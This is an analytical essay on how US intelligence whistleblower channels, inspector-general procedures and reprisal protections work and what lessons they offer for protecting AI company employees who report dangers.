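# Intelligence community whistleblower channels as a model for protecting AI employees who report dangers

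## What is an intelligence whistleblower channel, and why compare it with AI companies?

A whistleblower is someone inside an organisation, usually an employee or contractor, who reports wrongdoing or danger to a person who may be able to stop it. In most workplaces, that person could be a manager, a regulator, a member of Congress or a reporter. People who work for US intelligence agencies have fewer choices because much of what they know is secret and they cannot legally share it with the press. In 1998, Congress gave them a whistleblower channel, a set route for taking a complaint through a government watchdog to lawmakers allowed to see secrets.

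Employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also have confidential knowledge about possible dangers, and since 2024 some of them have been asking for a safe way to report it. The intelligence channel is an obvious model to consider because it is old enough to have a track record, and Congress has amended the law around it several times as gaps became apparent.

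The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, publishes guidance on whistleblowing for their staff. Its *An overview of whistleblowing and whistleblower protections* describes lawful whistleblowing as getting "the right information to the right people" without unauthorised disclosure. The right information is evidence that someone has broken a law or rule, badly mismanaged public business, squandered public money or misused official power, or evidence of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. A report that meets the law's conditions on content, recipient and manner is a protected disclosure. Punishing someone for making one is reprisal, which employment lawyers usually call retaliation.

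Whistleblower laws can do three things, and many do only one or two. They can provide a route, meaning a named recipient and a procedure for reaching them. They can provide protection, making it illegal for an employer to punish the reporter and giving the reporter somewhere to seek a remedy. And they can impose a duty to act, requiring the recipient to investigate the report, pass it on or answer it.

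The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (ICWPA) gave employees a route for taking complaints to Congress but, despite its name, did not protect them from reprisal for using it. In *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a legislative history written for Congress, DeVine (2024) found no specific provision in the Act against reprisal. Fourteen years after the Act passed, a U.S. Senate committee was still pointing out that it offered no redress to employees who suffered for using the route. The Act does require an inspector general to judge whether a complaint is credible and the agency head to send credible complaints to Congress.

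Legal protection can also be worth little in practice. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 barred reprisals against most federal employees and created an Office of Special Counsel to investigate such reprisals. In 1984 the head of that office, K. William O'Connor, said that as a private attorney he would advise a potential whistleblower, "unless you're in a position to retire or are independently wealthy, don't do it," according to *National Security Whistleblowers*, a 2005 history from the Congressional Research Service. Federal employees seem to have agreed. In surveys that Senator Carl Levin cited to the Senate in 1989, about 70 percent of those who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it, and the share who stayed silent for fear of reprisal rose from 20 percent in 1980 to 37 percent in 1983.

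### Secrets and the people who oversee them

The intelligence community is a group of 18 government organisations that collect and analyse information about foreign governments, groups and individuals. ODNI's *Members of the IC* lists two independent agencies (ODNI itself and the Central Intelligence Agency, or CIA), nine organisations in the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA), and seven in other departments, including the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

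Intelligence agencies get some of their best information from sensitive sources and methods, such as an informant or an intercepted line, which they may lose once the other side learns of them. GAO's *Intelligence Agencies* (1996) explains that the agencies therefore classify most intelligence, which puts it under formal rules of secrecy, and share it only with people who need to know it. A security clearance is the government's finding that a person is eligible to see classified material. Under the definition in ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?*, access requires both that finding and a need to know the particular information. The U.S. Senate committee observed that when an agency withdraws an employee's clearance, the employee typically loses the job as well.

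An inspector general is an official inside an agency who audits and investigates it, takes complaints from its staff, and reports to its head and to Congress. Congress set up the first large group of them in 1978, in twelve agencies. The senators behind the law expected employees' complaints to be reliable because of their position in the agency, and thought most employees would rather use an effective internal channel than go public.

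The CIA had an inspector general from 1952, but only by its own administrative decision. The Iran-Contra affair, which became public in 1986, revealed that the CIA and other agencies had evaded legal restrictions and misled Congress about covert operations. The congressional investigators concluded that the CIA's in-house inspector had lacked the "manpower, resources or tenacity" to find out key facts, and in 1989 Congress gave the agency an inspector general by statute. In 2010 Congress added the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG), who can take complaints from all 18 organisations.

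These officials are only partly independent. The CIA's director, for example, can stop an investigation on national security grounds, but must explain why to Congress within seven days. Their standing is also currently in dispute. *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reports that lawmakers of both parties and good-government groups expected recent moves by the Trump administration to discourage whistleblowing.

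The channel ends at two committees of Congress, the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. They oversee the agencies on behalf of other members of Congress and the public, who cannot see most of the agencies' work. Their staff need security clearances to handle the reports they receive.

### Why the 1989 Act left intelligence employees out

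Most other federal employees rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), the Act protects civil servants who disclose what they "reasonably believe" to be evidence of wrongdoing or danger of the kinds listed above. A belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could have reached the same conclusion. If the disclosure contributed to a dismissal or demotion, the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent tribunal, can order the agency to take corrective action, unless the agency proves that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Employees can appeal the Board's decisions to a federal court.

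Congress had already excluded the main intelligence agencies from the first version of this scheme in 1978, and it kept them out in 1989. The law now excludes the FBI, the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and ODNI by name. The FBI has its own provision. The President may exclude any other unit whose main function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but only before the punishment in question.

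The Act's exclusion is narrower than DeVine's description, which covers everyone in the intelligence community. For example, an analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau is excluded only if the President has made that determination. In 2004 a federal appeals court refused to let the Board infer such a determination from documents suggesting that a Navy office did mostly intelligence work.

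Even employees the Act covers lose its protection if they publicly disclose information that a statute or executive order requires them to keep secret. They may still take that information to the Special Counsel or an inspector general.

The exclusion was meant to protect secrets. In 2012 the U.S. Senate committee said that intelligence agencies run highly classified programmes and must guard them closely from public disclosure. An ordinary employment case seemed to risk exposing them, because the two sides exchange documents and outside judges hear the case.

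GAO, the audit office of Congress, tested that assumption and found it weak. Its staff read 40 NSA and DIA files on dismissals and other penalties from 1993 and 1994, and 39 contained no classified information. Military veterans, who made up about a fifth of the NSA's civilian staff and about a third of the DIA's, could already appeal to the Board. GAO concluded that Congress could extend standard job protections to the employees of all three agencies it had studied "without undue risk to national security". The agencies would need to keep their power to dismiss people summarily in rare cases, and to give judges and lawyers clearances where necessary.

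The CIA and the Defense Department disagreed. The CIA also would not let GAO see its files, so the evidence covers only the NSA and the DIA. These were general personnel cases, and a whistleblower's case is more likely than most to depend on secret information. Still, the finding is evidence against any public or private employer's argument that people who do confidential work cannot have an outside remedy.

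### What the two settings share

The strongest case for the comparison is that insiders in both settings see a danger first. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that the people who helped make a model are often the only ones who know enough to identify its risks. They add that insiders matter even where the state has many other sources of information. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices a heavily regulated industry, has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion under a programme that began in 2012.

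Outsiders cannot easily check what the organisation tells them. When Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and Taft ordered federal employees to approach Congress only through their department heads, lawmakers complained that they would hear "only one side of a case", and in 1912 they passed a law guaranteeing employees the right to speak to Congress. The intelligence committees still depend heavily on what the agencies choose to send. Lawmakers temporarily stopped receiving ODNI's reports after the US intervention in Iran in June 2025, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters investigation, which Radar Online's *Intelligence Rift Deepens Under Trump as CIA Stops Co-Authoring Reports* (2026) summarises. Officials face a similar problem when they want to know what an AI company has found in its own tests. Safety evaluations before release, outside audits and incident reports could all help,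 but Bullock and Arnold noted in mid-2025 that the United States had mostly not made these compulsory.

Careless disclosure can also cause harm. A leaked cable may expose an informant. A public account of how to get past a model's safeguards may help the people those safeguards are meant to stop. A detailed complaint about poor security may show a thief where to find the model's weights. These are the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who copies them can run it.

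If both silence and publicity are dangerous, a trusted channel is valuable because it offers a third choice. Rajesh De of the Justice Department, speaking for the Obama administration, told the Senate that a well-built system that protects people only when they use the proper channel should reduce leaks. DeVine makes the same argument but qualifies it with "arguably". This is a sensible prediction about how frightened employees behave, but neither man offered figures to support it.

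### Where they differ

Congress funds and oversees the intelligence agencies, and it can place an inspector general inside each one with orders to keep lawmakers informed. AI companies are private, and no official inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind answers to both the chief executive and Congress. A channel for AI employees would therefore need someone outside the company to receive reports. The 1989 Act also does not cover private employers.

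Contracts and trade secret law protect most of an AI company's secrets, while classification rules protect an intelligence agency's. This difference makes part of Congress's task easier. Presidents since Washington have claimed constitutional authority over national security information, and in 1998 Congress rewrote its plans for the intelligence channel to accommodate that claim. No company has comparable authority, so if an employment contract forbids an engineer to report a danger to the government, Congress can make that term unenforceable.

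A contract that restricts what employees can say may deter them even if a court would refuse to enforce it. In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had pressured departing staff to sign away the right to criticise it or lose equity they had already earned. The company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Bullock and Arnold think a court might well refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to risk being sued. They also take seriously the companies' concern that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee give valuable technical secrets to a competitor and call it whistleblowing.

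### Dangers that break no law

The largest gap in AI employees' legal protection is in the kinds of reports it covers. Private-sector whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for instance, covers illegal corporate activity. In 2025, Bullock and Arnold considered California's general whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies, but it covers only violations of law. Current and former AI employees pointed out in a 2024 open letter that many of the dangers they worry about break no law.

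Bullock and Arnold give an example in which a company's routine safety test shows that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to keep up with its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get round, misdescribes the test results in public, and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but before one it is quite uncertain whether the company has broken any law. An employee fired for quietly giving the test results to a government agency might have no legal claim.

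Other workers do not face this problem. Federal employees under the 1989 Act may report a "substantial and specific danger" whether or not anyone has broken a rule, and railroad workers are protected when they report "hazardous safety or security conditions". Employees of federal contractors are also protected when they report dangers, which could help staff at an AI company that holds a government contract. California's SB 53 has since protected some employees who report some AI dangers, and a bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further.

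A danger standard is harder to apply than a legal one. A court can look up whether a rule exists, but it has to judge whether a danger is substantial and specific, and Bullock and Arnold expect that fears of highly speculative future harm would probably fail that test. The intelligence statutes set a similar limit. The 1998 Act accepts complaints about a "serious or flagrant problem" as well as broken laws, but excludes differences of opinion on public policy. An engineer who believes her company is releasing a model too soon may think she is reporting a danger, while her managers, who have seen the same test results, call it a disagreement about acceptable risk.

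## How does a complaint get from an intelligence employee to Congress?

Before 1998, an intelligence employee who wanted to tell Congress about secret wrongdoing could ask her managers for permission or go to the intelligence committees without it. Few employees did either, and some feared reprisal whichever they chose. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998), the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the bill that became the ICWPA, describes how committee members and staff asked junior and mid-level officers what would make them come forward. The officers wanted a recognised channel inside their own agencies that would protect their careers and the secrets in their complaints. Agency psychologists gave the committee the same advice.

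Until 1996 the agencies and the committees had an unwritten understanding. Managers might discourage employees from approaching the committees but, as far as the House committee knew, did not punish those who did. That November the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, undermined this understanding in a memorandum. It wrote the memorandum at the request of a panel reviewing the case of a State Department official accused of passing secrets to a member of the House committee. The Office concluded that no Act of Congress could give lower-ranking employees a right to give national security information to a member of Congress without official permission.

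### The constitutional objection

The Office reasoned that the President's constitutional roles as commander of the armed forces, head of the executive branch and the country's representative abroad give him the final say over who receives intelligence, even when the recipient is Congress. Randolph Moss of the Justice Department told the House committee in 1998 that a law letting employees bypass the President's officers would conflict with Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the President's powers.

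Louis Fisher, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, disagreed. He argued that the framers made the President commander in chief to repel sudden attacks and keep the military under civilian control. He found no evidence that they meant to deny Congress the information it needs to supervise the executive branch. The House committee sided with Fisher, though it had acknowledged in 1980 that the courts had never settled the question.

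In March 1998 the Senate went further, voting 93 to 1 for a bill that would have required the President to tell employees that they could lawfully take classified evidence of wrongdoing to Congress. The White House threatened a veto.

The administration also had practical objections, which the House committee found compelling. The President may limit notice of a sensitive covert action to a few congressional leaders, and a whistleblower could reveal the action to the rest of the committee and its staff. A complaint might alert a suspected spy to an FBI investigation. A State Department lawyer pointed out that a leak could have wrecked Henry Kissinger's secret talks with China before President Nixon's visit.

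Porter Goss, the committee's chairman, proposed a compromise. Under his bill, a complaint would go to an inspector general, then to the agency head, and only then to Congress. He borrowed this route from the 1978 law on inspectors general. Under that law, inspectors general report serious problems through the agency head, because the Justice Department had raised a similar objection at the time. Goss's first draft also let the agency head block a complaint in exceptional circumstances and made the new channel the only lawful one. Moss testified that this version was constitutional. After two hearings, Goss removed both the blocking power and the exclusivity rule, so an agency head worried about an especially sensitive secret would have to negotiate with the committee.

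Congress and the executive branch never resolved the constitutional argument. The committee's bill included a finding that the law does not require employees to get permission before taking classified evidence of wrongdoing to the intelligence committees, but the executive branch did not accept this. Complaints go through the agency head largely because the President claims control over secrets, so a law for private companies would not need to route complaints through a company's chief executive.

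### What counts as an urgent concern

The channel carries only an urgent concern, which DeVine sets out in its current form. It can be any of these:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or executive order, or failing in how the government funds, administers or carries out an intelligence activity, provided that it is a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy;
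- a false statement to Congress about a material fact concerning an intelligence activity, or the deliberate withholding of such a fact;
- reprisal, or a threat of reprisal, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern.

An analyst who thinks a lawful surveillance programme does more diplomatic harm than good has a policy disagreement, but if she knows that her agency exaggerated the programme's results to the Senate committee, she has an urgent concern.

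The definition used to be narrower. A problem of the first kind had to involve classified information, and a complaint to the ICIG also had to concern something within the responsibility of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the intelligence community. In 2019 the Justice Department relied on this wording in *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* to conclude that a complaint about a President's phone call to a foreign leader was not an urgent concern. Congress removed both conditions in the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023.

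An employee could easily miss the change. Congress amended the Inspector General Act on 23 December 2022, but four days later it replaced the Act with a new version based on the text as of October 2021, so *Title 5* of the U.S. Code still shows the requirement for classified information and gives the amendment only in a note underneath. ODNI's staff web page *Making Lawful Disclosures* also has the old wording. Another ODNI page, *Whistleblower Protection Laws*, lists gross waste and substantial dangers to public health or safety as urgent concerns, but those categories come from general whistleblower law and are not in the ICWPA definition. Employees should not have to work out which official description is right when deciding whether to risk their careers on a complaint.

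### Hotline reports

A complaint to an inspector general does not have to be an urgent concern, and most are not. The ICIG runs a hotline for allegations of fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement. Employees, contractors and members of the public can reach it by phone, email, post, fax, web form or drop box, or in person. The ICIG can refer an allegation to another office, conduct a preliminary review or open a full investigation. An employee who suspects a contractor of padding its invoices would normally start with the hotline.

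*ICIG Features* explains that the ICIG has a separate form for urgent concerns because these complaints trigger duties and deadlines that a hotline report does not. The complainant must intend to report the matter to Congress. The complainant must also work for an intelligence organisation or one of its contractors, or have worked there when the events took place.

The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026, includes an example of each condition. One person alleged that a defence contractor was using top secret information to make supposedly unclassified products and selling them to foreign militaries. The ICIG ruled that this person could not use the urgent concern procedure because their employer was not part of the intelligence community. It referred the allegation to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement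 agencies. Another complainant decided not to report to Congress after all, which ended the urgent concern procedure, but the ICIG kept the allegations under review.

### Three weeks to Congress

The 1998 Act directed complaints to the inspectors general of the CIA, the Defense Department, the Justice Department and other departments with intelligence units. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) later had its own inspector general, who could investigate only ODNI. The Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) replaced that official in 2010. An NSA employee can now go to the ICIG or the Defense Department's inspector general. If she files with the NSA's inspector general instead, that office has seven days to forward the complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general.

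Suppose an NSA analyst discovers that a collection programme is still running after her agency told the Senate committee that it had ended. She files a complaint with the ICIG on Monday 22 February 2027. The complaint must be in writing, but if she cannot submit it that way, the ICIG must write down her spoken account and treat it as a written complaint. She may also tell any member of the two intelligence committees, or their staff, that she has filed and on what date, so the committees can learn of the complaint before anyone sends it to them.

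On 1 March the analyst confirms to the ICIG that she intends to report the matter to Congress. The ICIG then has 14 calendar days, counting 1 March, to decide whether her complaint appears credible. On 14 March he finds that it does and sends it to the DNI. The DNI has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate committees and may add comments, so it must reach them by 21 March. The ICIG must tell the analyst about each action within three days, so she should hear about the credibility finding by 17 March and, if the DNI used all seven days, about the delivery to Congress by 24 March.

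An agency head who decides that a complaint creates a conflict of interest must return it to the inspector general. Under Title 5, the inspector general then sends it to the DNI and, if the agency belongs to the Defense Department, to the Secretary of Defense.

The 14 days used to start when the inspector general received the complaint, which would have made the deadline in this example 7 March. Congress changed the starting point in December 2024. PolicyRisk's *Title 50*, a summary of the law governing the ICIG, gives the new rule, while ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* gives the old one. An employee who relied on ODNI's version might think the 14 days had started when they had not. It is probably safest to confirm the intention to go to Congress in the complaint itself.

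The 2024 amendments also opened the procedure to former employees and contractors. They protect people who give an inspector general classified information they were not cleared to see. If they follow the security rules when handing it over, the law treats the disclosure as authorised.

### How much can an inspector general check in 14 days?

The House committee had proposed giving the inspector general 60 days to decide whether a complaint was credible. It also wanted that decision to be a light check on the allegations as the employee reported them, and it did not want the inspector general to have the power to block a complaint permanently.

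The ICIG seems to have demanded more than that in recent decisions. In one case from the 2026 report, a complainant alleged that a former intelligence employee had violated an executive order by telling a subordinate to collect information on US persons (mainly US citizens and permanent residents). The ICIG decided that this was not an urgent concern, partly because he found that no collection had taken place, that witnesses contradicted the complainant and that the agency had no records supporting the allegation. Missing records are a weak reason to reject a complaint about an instruction that may have been given only in conversation, though the published summary is short and the decision may well have been right.

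Inspectors general also depend on the agencies for evidence. The ICIG cannot subpoena intelligence agencies, according to PolicyRisk's summary, and his office has no direct technical access to most of their records. Fox (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told the House committee about a complaint he received as ICIG in January 2026 concerning how one agency had investigated ODNI staff. When Fox asked the agency for its records, its inspector general's office replied that it was not aware of any "responsive documents", although it had been reviewing the same matter for eight days. On the fourteenth day, Fox had to make his decision without being confident that his investigators had the evidence they needed. The 2026 report describes what may be the same case, in which the ICIG found no urgent concern and then received further evidence after the 14 days had ended.

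Fox had a reason to emphasise obstruction, because he was asking Congress for criminal investigators with law enforcement powers. But Tamara Johnson, the acting ICIG before him, had already written in the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) that difficulties getting data had kept her office from fully investigating certain whistleblower complaints.

The ICIG's position in the hierarchy is also awkward. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, only the President can remove him, and only after giving the intelligence committees detailed reasons 30 days in advance. But the ICIG works under the DNI's general supervision, so he sends every credible complaint to his own supervisor.

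### When the inspector general does not find the complaint credible

If the ICIG finds that the analyst's complaint does not appear credible, she may contact either or both intelligence committees herself. She may also do this if the ICIG forwards an inaccurate version, for example one that leaves out the false statement to the Senate. The House committee intended the employee alone to judge whether the version was accurate, although she has no right to see everything the inspector general gives Congress.

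Before she contacts the committees, she must send the DNI, through the ICIG, a statement of her complaint and notice that she intends to go to Congress. She must then obtain and follow the DNI's guidance, also requested through the ICIG, on how to contact the committees without exposing classified information. The guidance might name a secure room and the committee staff with the right clearances. The House committee expected that an employee could ask for this guidance anonymously.

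Section 416 of Title 5 sets no deadline for the official who gives security guidance, though it does set time limits for the inspector general's decision, the agency head's forwarding of a credible complaint and the notices to the complainant. The ICIG's flow chart of the parallel procedure in section 3033(k)(5) of Title 50 likewise shows the 14-day and seven-day limits but none for this step. The House committee's 1998 bill had no deadline for it either.

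If the analyst gives notice on 18 March, the law sets no deadline for the DNI to answer. The three-day rule does not help her, because it only requires the ICIG to report actions that someone has taken. The DNI cannot formally veto her complaint, but can delay it by not replying. Long delays do happen in this channel. In February 2026, the ICIG and the committees were still corresponding about a complaint that the complainant's lawyers, Whistleblower Aid (2026), date to mid-April 2025.

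The employee could go to the committees without guidance. The 1998 committee meant its procedure to supplement direct approaches, not to forbid them. But she would be relying on Congress's side of an unsettled constitutional argument, and DeVine notes that the protections against reprisal do not cover disclosures made outside the prescribed procedures.

Her position is worse if the ICIG decides that the complaint is not an urgent concern. On the ICIG's flow chart, the office decides whether a complaint meets the definition before it considers credibility. If the complaint does not meet the definition, the chart marks the ICWPA process as complete and shows no onward route to the committees. Title 5 allows direct contact when the inspector general does not find a complaint credible, but does not separately mention a complaint that falls outside the definition. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors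 general sole authority within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern. If an inspector general doubts the evidence, the complainant's access to the committees can therefore depend on whether he calls the complaint "not credible" or "not urgent".

The complainant cannot ask a court to correct any of this. Title 5 bars judicial review of actions that an inspector general or agency head takes under the procedure, including the credibility finding, the forwarding of the complaint and the security guidance. The section also gives her no right to sue over a failure to reply, which is arguably not an "action" covered by the bar. Her remaining recourse is to remind the committees that she has filed and hope that they put political pressure on the DNI. The procedure does not oblige the committees to investigate or reply, even when a complaint reaches them.

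### How often employees use the channel

Between October 2025 and March 2026 the ICIG received seven urgent concern complaints and sent none of them to the DNI or Congress. The ICIG decided that three were neither urgent nor apparently credible, and that two came from people not eligible to use the procedure. One complainant withdrew, and one complaint was still open when the period ended.

The hotline is much busier. The ICIG counts every approach to the hotline as a contact, including general questions and referrals from other offices. It counts a contact as a complaint if it contains a specific allegation within the office's remit. Contacts rose from 663 in fiscal year 2019 to a peak of 2,432 in 2024. The figures below combine the half-yearly numbers in the 2026 report. A federal fiscal year starts in October.

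| Fiscal year | Hotline contacts | Of which complaints |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 1,965 | 281 |
| 2024 | 2,432 | 293 |
| 2025 | 2,037 | 416 |
| 2026 (first half) | 1,177 | 318 |

Complaints have kept rising since contacts peaked. Employees may be seeing more wrongdoing, trusting the hotline more or just hearing about it more often, but the totals are not enough to tell which. Many complainants are not intelligence employees. Of the 318 complaints in the latest half-year, 101 came from members of the public and 111 from ODNI staff, compared with 17 from the NSA and 14 from the CIA, which both have their own inspectors general.

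Urgent concerns are a tiny share of hotline contacts. Fox told the House committee that his office had received 52 in the past five fiscal years, or about ten a year, from a community of roughly 120,000 employees, contractors and military personnel. If he meant fiscal years 2021 to 2025, that is about one for every 190 contacts. When Fox took office, he reviewed how his predecessors had handled these complaints and found "systemic delays and coordination problems". His statement does not include the number that reached Congress.

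The zero for the latest half-year is hard to interpret because there were only seven complaints, and at least one was really about an individual employment dispute, which the channel was never meant to handle. The zero could reflect either strict screening or weak complaints. It also covers only one office, and employees can file urgent concerns with the inspectors general of the CIA, the Defense Department and the Justice Department as well. In 2019 Congress ordered a system to notify the ICIG of whistleblower complaints made to the other inspectors general. By 2026 it still consisted of reports that staff compiled by hand from the few offices taking part, so the ICIG does not have a reliable count for the whole intelligence community.

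## What protects intelligence employees from reprisal, and how often has it worked?

Under the 1998 Act, an employee could report reprisal to Congress as an urgent concern, but it gave her no way to get her job back. Congress and President Obama added protections in stages between 2010 and 2022. These now formally cover almost everyone in the intelligence community, but in practice the agency that punished the employee still decides whether to remedy the reprisal.

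### How the protections grew

The first addition came in the 2010 law that created the ICIG. It barred anyone with power over an employee's job from punishing or threatening her for complaining to the ICIG, unless she knew the complaint was false or wilfully disregarded whether it was true. DeVine calls these provisions general because Congress did not explain how to apply them.

In October 2012, President Obama established a procedure for protecting intelligence employees from reprisal in Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), an order to the executive branch. It prohibits many punishments, including dismissal, demotion, a poor evaluation and an order to undergo psychiatric testing. It also prohibits agencies from using security clearances to punish whistleblowers. PPD-19 protects reports to supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general and the DNI, but it does not list Congress as a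 recipient. A later president could also have revoked it.

Title VI of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2014 dealt with both problems by making the protections statutory and adding the intelligence committees and their members to the list of recipients. Agency heads kept some special powers of dismissal. Under a note in the U.S. Code, for certain dismissals the agency head must determine that the dismissal is in the interest of the United States and tell the intelligence committees within 30 days.

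Contractors gained job protections later than employees did. A 2014 directive protected their clearances, but neither PPD-19 nor Title VI protected their jobs. Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who leaked secret documents to the press in 2013, said official channels offered no protection to someone in his position. Congress extended the job protections to contractors in January 2018, and in 2022 it extended the ban on reprisal to include threats. The FBI and the armed forces have separate rules.

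### From complaint to remedy

Suppose that, a month after the NSA analyst reported the secret collection programme, the agency moves her to a job with almost nothing to do. According to ODNI's guidance, she should report this to her own agency's inspector general, who may investigate. The move counts as reprisal only if her disclosure was protected and the agency moved her because of it.

The agency can defeat her claim by showing "by a preponderance of the evidence", meaning that it is more likely than not, that it would have moved her anyway. If her manager had drafted the transfer before she complained, she will probably lose. If the agency can only point to a couple of missed deadlines, the case is closer, and she should win if the evidence is evenly balanced. The 1989 Act requires most other federal agencies to meet a higher standard, clear and convincing evidence, and California's SB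 53 requires the same of employers.

If the inspector general rejects her claim, she has 60 days to ask the ICIG for an external review panel of three inspectors general, who can look at the case again. The ICIG decides whether to convene one after considering material from her, the agency head and the inspector general who rejected her claim. The ICIG normally chairs the panel and picks the other two members from the inspectors general of eleven agencies listed in the U.S. Code, but cannot pick the inspector general of the agency whose decision is under review.

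If the panel finds reprisal, it can recommend that the agency head restore the analyst, as nearly as practicable, to the position she would have had without the reprisal. It can also recommend that the agency reconsider her clearance. The agency head then has 90 days to give the recommendation "full consideration" and report what he has done. If he does not reply, the DNI must tell the President. Nobody in this process can order the agency head to accept the recommendation, and under PPD-19 he can also reject one from his own inspector general.

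This process can take about 19 months even if everyone meets their deadlines. The NSA inspector general aims to finish a reprisal investigation within 180 days. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), an audit of six intelligence inspectors general, describes guidance that gave the ICIG 45 days to decide whether to convene a panel. The panel then has 270 days, and the agency head has 90. The total is 585 days, assuming the analyst requests a panel immediately.

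Title VI gives an intelligence employee no right to sue and does not let courts review the agency's decision on her clearance. Most intelligence employees also cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal for federal employees, so they have no independent judge to hear their case. There are a few exceptions. For example, the Board ruled in 2006 that a person who transfers into an intelligence job keeps her old appeal rights if the agency did not warn her that she would lose them.

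The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that campaigns for stronger whistleblower laws, argues in *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* that enforcement is left to the people who allowed the reprisal. This is POGO's main criticism, and it asks Congress to let independent adjudicators grant relief. I expect any AI law that leaves the remedy to the company to have the same weakness, whether or not secrets are involved.

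### Why the clearance matters most

An analyst who loses her job can apply to another agency or to a contractor, but most of those jobs require a security clearance. Withdrawing her clearance can therefore end her career without a formal dismissal. This form of reprisal is also easier to disguise than dismissal, because the agency can describe it as a judgement about security.

Courts are especially reluctant to examine security clearance decisions. The leading case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), did not involve whistleblowing. The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine facility, because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, and then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could check whether the Navy had denied the clearance and followed the required procedures, but could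 not review the merits of the denial. The Court treated a clearance decision as a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, and considered the executive branch better placed than an outside board to make that prediction.

The Court left room for Congress to provide otherwise, but in Title VI Congress instead required agencies to set up their own appeals. An employee who alleges reprisal can keep her government job while she appeals, "to the extent practicable", but this does not restore her access to secrets in the meantime. This protection is of little use to a contractor, who has no government job to keep. Appeals are normally due within 90 days. Since 2022, someone who misses the deadline can get more time if she has substantial credible evidence of why she was late and why enforcing the limit would be unfair.

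Defense Department employees have a partial safeguard against an agency judging itself. The department's inspector general told GAO that the office investigates every allegation of clearance reprisal involving the department's personnel. Our analyst's clearance case would therefore go to investigators outside the NSA but still inside the Defense Department.

### Who has to keep the name secret

Reprisal is easiest to prevent when the manager never learns who complained. The law forbids an inspector general to reveal a complainant's identity without consent, unless disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation or is made to a Justice Department official deciding whether to prosecute. The first exception could matter a lot in a small office, where investigators may be unable to ask about an incident without making it obvious who reported it.

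The duty to keep a whistleblower's name confidential applies to the inspector general handling the complaint. DeVine points out that it does not bind a journalist or a member of Congress who discovers the name. Other laws add a little protection. The Privacy Act limits what agencies can release from their records, but it has an exception for disclosures to Congress. Another statute protects the identities of undercover officers. POGO wants Congress to make deliberately exposing a whistleblower a prohibited personnel practice and to let the whistleblower sue, though any compensation a court awarded would not restore her anonymity.

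### The finding against George Ellard

The first external review panel had to judge George Ellard, who had been the NSA's inspector general for nine years. In 2014, Ellard said publicly that Snowden could have come to him with his concerns.

An NSA employee had called the Defense Department inspector general's hotline to allege that the NSA had overspent on a conference in Nashville. According to Government Executive's *Why the NSA Inspector General Lost His Job (and Wants It Back)* (2016), someone told Ellard in 2013 who the employee was. The employee accused Ellard of then denying him or her an assignment in the NSA inspector general's Office of Investigations.

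The Defense Department's inspector general did not substantiate the complaint, so the employee appealed to the ICIG, Charles McCullough. McCullough stepped aside because he had once worked for Ellard, and the inspectors general of the Justice Department, the CIA and the Treasury heard the case instead. They conducted their own inquiry, interviewed witnesses, and found in May 2016 that Ellard had retaliated, as POGO's *NSA Watchdog Removed for Whistleblower Retaliation* reported that December. The NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, proposed firing Ellard, who appealed to the Secretary of Defense.

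The Libertarian Institute's *The Curious Case Of Ex-NSA Inspector General George Ellard* (2017) reports that the Secretary, Ash Carter, left office without deciding the appeal. Before that, the case had looked like a success for PPD-19. In July 2017 the Pentagon said that the NSA still employed Ellard. His lawyer said that an assistant secretary of defense's office had rejected the panel's finding and concluded that Ellard played no part in the decision about the assignment. The lawyer quoted the office's memorandum as calling the evidence of a retaliatory motive "so circumstantial and speculative that it lacks probity". Ellard was by then teaching at the National War College.

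Neither the panel's findings nor the memorandum is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the assistant secretary's office corrected a real mistake. But the office belonged to the same department as the NSA, and it overruled three inspectors general from outside that department without publishing its reasons. The accused official could also appeal the panel's decision, while the statute on panels gives no appeal to an employee who loses. POGO could not find out what remedy, if any, the NSA gave the complainant.

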